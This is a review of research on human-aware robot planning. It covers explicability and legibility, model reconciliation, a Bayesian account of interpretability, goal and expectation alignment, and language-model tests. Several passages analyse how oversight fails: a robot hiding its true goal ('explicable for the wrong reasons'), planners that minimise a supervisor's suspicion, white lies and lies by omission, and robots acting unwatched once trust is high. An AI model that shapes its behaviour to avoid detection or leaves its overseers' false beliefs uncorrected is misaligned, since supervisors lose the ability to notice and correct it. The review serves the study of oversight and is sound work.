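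By counting corrections, MEGA treats them all as equally useful. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström measure usefulness directly for a related problem, where the user doesn't know the robot's goal and the robot can announce some of its planned actions. The robot estimates the user's beliefs and announces the actions that would most increase the probability of its real plan under that estimate. In their tests, these tended to be actions that directly achieved part of the goal, so a robot that announces its plan starting from the end does almost as well at first.

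An observer may also understand a plan and still not want it. Model reconciliation takes the robot model as fixed, so people learn why they are not getting the plan they expected but not how they could get it. Caglar (2025) combines these explanations with "excuses", which are changes to the robot or its surroundings that would make the expected plan the best one. The work appears in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, a dissertation that Sreedharan supervised, and in a conference paper, *Excuse My Explanations*.

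In the main example, a person expects a robot to leave a room by door B and go down a corridor, but it leaves by another door and takes a longer route. The explanation is that door B is locked and the robot can't open locked doors. The excuse is that it could have taken the expected route if someone had unlocked the door and switched on the corridor lights. Neither includes the fact that the robot can't move in the dark, so a person who heard both wouldn't know why the lights matter. The combined answer has to add this fact, which makes it longer than the explanation and excuse put together. There may also be no combined answer, if no permitted change would make the expected plan the best one.

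Caglar tested the three kinds of answer on 90 people, who watched videos of a real robot arranging blocks. Each person received only one kind. The groups differed significantly in how clear they found the answers and in how well they felt they could get the robot to do what they wanted, but not in satisfaction, workload or trust.

### Repeated encounters

MEGA treats each task as the observer's first with the robot, but a commander who has heard that a corridor is blocked will remember it on the next mission. A correction that seems not worth making for one task may be worthwhile if it saves the robot from clearing rubble every day, but MEGA's objective doesn't count this later benefit. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that a robot with a software update could reveal its new abilities a few at a time and otherwise behave as it did before. The work on model reconciliation also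 includes a longer kind of explanation for repeated use, which remains valid whatever else the observer later learns about the robot's model.

Wang and colleagues account for learning more simply. For each action, their robot keeps a list of the actions that a particular user expects to follow it. When the robot is about to do something that is not on the list, it explains itself and adds the action to the list. It won't explain the same step again, because the method assumes that one explanation is enough.

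Sreedharan also worked with Zahra Zahedi and others on *Trust-Aware Planning* (2023), in which the robot tracks how much its supervisor trusts it. While trust is low, the robot follows explicable plans even when they are less efficient. Once trust is high, the supervisor is less likely to watch closely or step in, and the robot can follow its most efficient plans without explaining them. This makes sense if the supervisor and the robot have the same goal and the robot's model is right. If either condition fails, checking would help, but the supervisor is no longer doing it.

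Another experiment in Caglar's dissertation shows that trust can rise while people's choices get worse. 120 people chose between a robot's recommended path, which took them past advertisements they had to watch, and an equally safe path without advertisements. Some received explanations of the robot's behaviour only. Others also learned that the designer had arranged the surroundings so that the robot would pass the advertisements. This second group trusted the robot more than people who received no explanation (an average of 0.81 against 0.74). But in the scenarios with two paths, they chose the one without advertisements only 18% of the time, compared with 56% for people who received only the robot's explanations. Caglar infers from their comments that many had understood the designer's aim and decided to help with it. They had little reason not to, because the advertisements took little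 time.

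## What a supervisor can conclude from behaviour that looks right

A supervisor has to infer what an agent is trying to do from its behaviour. The definitions in the 2019 survey count the plans and goals that fit the agent's behaviour so far. They don't account for how likely the observer thinks each one is, or for the possibility that the observer is wrong about all of them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues filled both gaps in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2021).

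### An observer who may be wrong about the agent

In their example, a floor manager observes a robot assistant in an office. The robot can move left, right and down but not up, and it never revisits a cell. From experience, the manager thinks the robot is delivering either coffee or mail, though it might be doing something else. It is in fact delivering coffee.

The manager starts with some degree of belief in each explicit model, here one for coffee and one for mail. The rest goes to the unknown model, the hypothesis that none of the explicit models is right. While watching, the manager updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

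P(M | τ) = P(τ | M) × P(M) / (the sum of the same product over all models),

where τ is the behaviour so far, P(M) is the earlier belief in model M, and P(τ | M) is how likely the behaviour would be if M were right.

For an explicit model, a common choice is to make P(τ | M) proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the cost of the behaviour. With a high β, the observer expects almost only the lowest-cost plans. A lower β suits an observer who can't tell plans of similar cost apart. The unknown model corresponds to β = 0. It assumes the agent acts at random, so every behaviour has the same small probability.

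The three properties then become:

- explicability = the sum of P(M | τ) over the explicit models = 1 − P(unknown | τ)
- legibility = the sum of P(M | τ) over the explicit models that contain the agent's true goal
- predictability = the sum over all models of P(τ′ | τ, M) × P(M | τ), where τ′ is what the agent will actually do next

The paper defines these scores only up to a constant factor, and its last formula has P(M) where the rules of probability require the updated belief, P(M | τ). The legibility formula works for any feature of the robot model, such as whether the robot can open doors.

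The numbers below are invented to show how the formulas work. The manager initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to coffee, 0.45 to mail and 0.10 to the unknown model. Path A is a good start for either errand. Path B heads for the coffee. Path C is a long detour from which the robot can still reach the coffee but not the mail, because it can't move up.

| Path | Likelihood if coffee | Likelihood if mail | Likelihood if unknown | Explicability | Legibility |
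|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

For path B, the products are 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 for coffee, 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009 for mail and 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 for the unknown model, which add up to 0.2215. Legibility is 0.2025 / 0.2215, or about 0.91. Explicability also includes the mail model, so it is 0.2115 / 0.2215, or about 0.95.

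Path C shows why the unknown model matters. Without it, coffee would be the only remaining possibility, and the path would score a perfect 1 for legibility. Earlier work on legibility left out the unknown model, so a planner could choose an absurd detour because it was even less likely under every other goal. This is probably also why some of the most "legible" plans in Persiani and Hellström's tests went in loops. With the unknown model included, the manager is more likely to conclude that something is wrong with the robot.

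Legibility can never exceed explicability, because it is the sum of the beliefs in some of the models included in explicability. An inexplicable plan is therefore also illegible. A plan can still be explicable but illegible, as path A shows.

Predictability can be high when legibility is low. In one of the paper's examples, the robot reaches a point where going down the corridor is the most likely next move for both errands, so the manager can predict that move without knowing which errand the robot is on.

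In this account, surprise also depends on what the agent could have done instead. A slightly wasteful route is more surprising if the robot had many better options than if it had only one. An earlier version, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), presented user studies to support this and other predictions. In 2021 the group described its studies as preliminary and called for further tests.

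### What surprise tells a supervisor

Path C raises the manager's belief in the unknown model from 0.10 to 0.69. Surprise like this is a sign that supervisors have the wrong model of the agent, but it doesn't show which model is right.

Behaviour that looks normal is weaker evidence. Path A lowers the belief in the unknown model from 0.10 to 0.024. If the manager carried the result over from one task to the next, three such trips would lower it to about 0.001. But if the robot had a third goal that the manager had never thought of, and that goal required the same trips, the numbers would be the same. The manager would then be almost certain, wrongly, that the robot's model was one of the known ones.

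The unknown model doesn't help much here because it represents an agent that acts at random, and this robot doesn't. Sreedharan and colleagues also assume that the observer doesn't expect the agent to model the observer, which avoids reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. So the manager never considers that the robot may have chosen path A because it would look normal.

### Does acting as expected keep an agent understandable?

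One could argue that explicable behaviour aids oversight. On this argument, if an agent does what its supervisor expects, the supervisor's mental model of it must be roughly right, and will stay right for as long as the agent keeps behaving as expected. If the agent ever departs from that model, the supervisor will be surprised and can step in.

The first step fails because behaviour can be explicable even when the observer is wrong about the goal, as Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge in the survey. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati call such decisions "explicable for the wrong reasons". In their example, a supervisor asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot climbs over rubble to follow the route the supervisor expects, but its goal was always to enjoy the pool after a day's work, which the supervisor cannot infer from the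 route.

The second step has a different problem, which is that an agent that acts as expected leaves the observer's mistakes in place. It only needs to plan for explicability when the observer's mental model is wrong, since otherwise its own best plan would already look right. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such behaviour could count as a white lie, meant to make the interaction easier. They also describe a milder version, in which the agent chooses whichever of its own optimal plans best fits the observer's expectations. They call this a lie by omission, because the agent doesn't accept a worse plan to mislead the observer but still leaves the false belief uncorrected. Either may be harmless for a single task. But if a commander watches a robot climb over rubble as if the way were clear, and then sends a person down the same corridor, it would have been better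 for the robot to act unexpectedly.

As for the last step, an explicable planner works directly against the warning it relies on. In the Bayesian account, the planner minimises

α₁ P(unknown | τ₁) + α₂ P(unknown | τ₂) + …,

where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the behaviour up to each step and the α's are weights. The planner is looking for the behaviour that makes the supervisor least likely to suspect that their picture is wrong. When the picture really is wrong, that suspicion would be correct. A lack of surprise is therefore good evidence only if the agent did not choose its behaviour to avoid surprise.

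A true explanation from the agent corrects the supervisor's mental model, but the shortest one can leave some mistakes in place, as it did with the commander's map. In another version of the pool story, the robot takes a detour and explains that rubble blocks the direct route in two places. Later the supervisor notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. That way is blocked too, but the robot hadn't said so because its plan already made sense without that detail.

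The same rule can leave a difference in goals unexplained. If the robot's plan is optimal both for its own goal and for the goal the supervisor has in mind, the supervisor sees nothing wrong, so the shortest explanation is empty. A false explanation can also satisfy the supervisor, although Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that someone would have to program an agent to give one.

### What people want and what they expect

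A mistake that remains in the supervisor's mental model of the agent can do harm the next time the supervisor gives an instruction, because people choose their instructions partly by predicting what the agent will do with them. In an example from a 2023 article by Sreedharan, a person asks a robot for tea without saying which tea bags to use, because the good ones are on the shelf next to the robot and the person expects it to use them. The robot can't reach the shelf, so it uses the bad tea bags from the next room.

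The person here wants good tea and expects the robot to reach for the shelf. Explicable planning matches the behaviour the person expects, and usually assumes that they have stated the goal correctly and completely. Value alignment, the problem of making an agent serve what its user really wants, is about outcomes, and if the person is wrong about the robot, the behaviour they expect may not produce the outcome they expect. Sreedharan describes value alignment as the inverse of explanation, in that the agent tries to work out the person's original expectations and meet them rather than change them.

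Sreedharan and Kambhampati proposed this view in a position paper, *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*. Malek Mechergui then developed it with Sreedharan, who also supervised Mechergui's 2024 master's thesis on the subject.

### Working out the goal behind an instruction

In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) call a stated goal misaligned if the robot can achieve it without achieving everything the person wants. They argue that much research on value alignment has focused on the difficulty of writing a good reward function and has overlooked a more basic cause of misalignment, which is that people mispredict what the agent will do.

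Asking "is that all you want?" doesn't solve the problem. Nobody asking for tea would think to add that it should contain water. The method therefore also asks the person for a plan. Suppose the person tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb to the top of the cupboard and make tea with the good leaves up there. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can simulate the plan in the mental model and see what final state the person expects. This gives

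stated goal ⊆ true goal ⊆ expected final state.

If the robot can bring about every fact in the expected final state, it does so and needs to ask nothing. Otherwise it asks about the facts one at a time, such as whether it matters that the tea is made with good leaves. To decide what to ask first, it estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the goal:

P(f is part of the goal) ∝ e^(−β |C(person's plan) − C(cheapest plan that also achieves f)|),

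with both costs taken from the mental model. The ladder is a pointless detour if any tea will do, so good leaves probably belong to the goal. But "the robot used the ladder" explains the detour equally well, which is why the robot has to ask. In this example it asked 4.2 questions on average over ten runs.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one fact from each stated goal and made the mental model wrong by deleting some preconditions and effects. The robot needed to ask no questions in 13 of the problems. In the other 12, its average question counts add up to 121, against 192 for a robot that asked about every fact. In one rover problem it still asked about 29 questions, which is a lot for anyone to answer. The answers came from the known goals of the test problems, so the experiment did not test whether people could give them reliably.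 The method also needs an accurate mental model.

A robot using this method can still surprise people, because it tries to produce the outcome they expected but may use completely different means.

*Expectation Alignment*, also by Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), extends the idea to reward functions and to actions with uncertain results. An agent might have two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who mixes them up. Any reward that would lead to the safe state in the supervisor's mental model then makes the real agent press the wrong switch, while a reward that works for the real agent would look wrong to the supervisor. *Expectation Alignment* concludes that there may be no single "true" reward for an agent to discover. But the supervisor's expectation that the agent will reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one makes sense in both models.

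The method finds the policies (rules for what to do in each state) that are best in the mental model for the reward the person wrote. States that none of these policies visits may be ones the person wants to avoid, and states that all of them visit may be goals. The robot then looks for a policy of its own that avoids the former and reaches the latter. If it can't find one, it asks questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?"

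In tests on small grid worlds, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the type and size of the grid, and took less than four minutes. For comparison, Mechergui and Sreedharan adapted inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of the true one. The adapted version's policies violated between about one and six expectations on average. Their own method is guaranteed to violate none if the mental model is accurate and the answers are true. The comparison shows the value of asking, but it is weaker evidence about inverse reward design itself, because they replaced that method's main inference step with a shortcut.

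Sreedharan presented the wider programme in a short 2025 conference paper, *Using Human-Aware AI as a Framework to Achieve Intent Alignment*. Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan instead change the robot's surroundings so that its ordinary behaviour leads to what the user expects, an approach first described in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024).

### Evidence that mistaken beliefs distort feedback

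All of this assumes that people's beliefs about an agent affect what they tell it. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), which did not involve Sreedharan, tested a closely related assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie without falling off a cliff. Some read that the ground was stable, others that it was slippery and sloped towards the edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to stop a plan and force a new one. They never saw Elfie carry out a plan.

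All participants had the same goal, but those who read that the ground was stable rated the cliff edge as less risky and favoured more direct routes. The change in perceived risk accounted for a shift in feedback of 0.59 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 when they showed ice (0.15 to 0.55). The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. A system that learned from this feedback without considering people's beliefs could wrongly infer a preference for long routes from what was only a fear of slipping.

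The risk ratings explain only part of the instructions' effect. With the icy pictures, the unexplained part was about twice as large as the explained part. Some participants may simply have followed the hint in the text. Most participants were students at one university, and the two instructions were extremely different. Still, the result is a problem for a supervisor who relies on being able to interrupt an agent, because interruptions also reflected mistaken beliefs.

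In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) found something similar for beliefs about the agent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In their human study, people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected those judgements, and simple interventions could change the beliefs. Their simulations also suggest that people judging an agent's behaviour often shouldn't assume it will act optimally.

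### Can language models find the missing goal?

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested language models on goal alignment, which is whether a model can work out what a user wants. The test doesn't measure explicability, legibility or predictability. In their example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

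In one experiment, several open-weight models were given the robot model, the mental model, the person's plan and an incomplete goal, and were asked for the full goal. None of them asked a question unless prompted to. In a second experiment, the models were prompted to ask questions, and another language model answered as the user.

Asking helped Gemma-4-26B much more than Qwen3.5-27B. With one wording of the prompt, the average share of problems that Gemma got completely right across five types of problem rose from 18% to 24%, while Qwen's share fell from 29% to 24%. With another wording, Gemma's share rose from 12% to 27% and Qwen's barely changed. After asking, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's answers with such goals rose from 11% to 36%.

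The simulated user may have caused part of the problem. It sometimes listed the whole goal, which left nothing to work out, and sometimes gave false information, such as stating that the incomplete goal was exhaustive.
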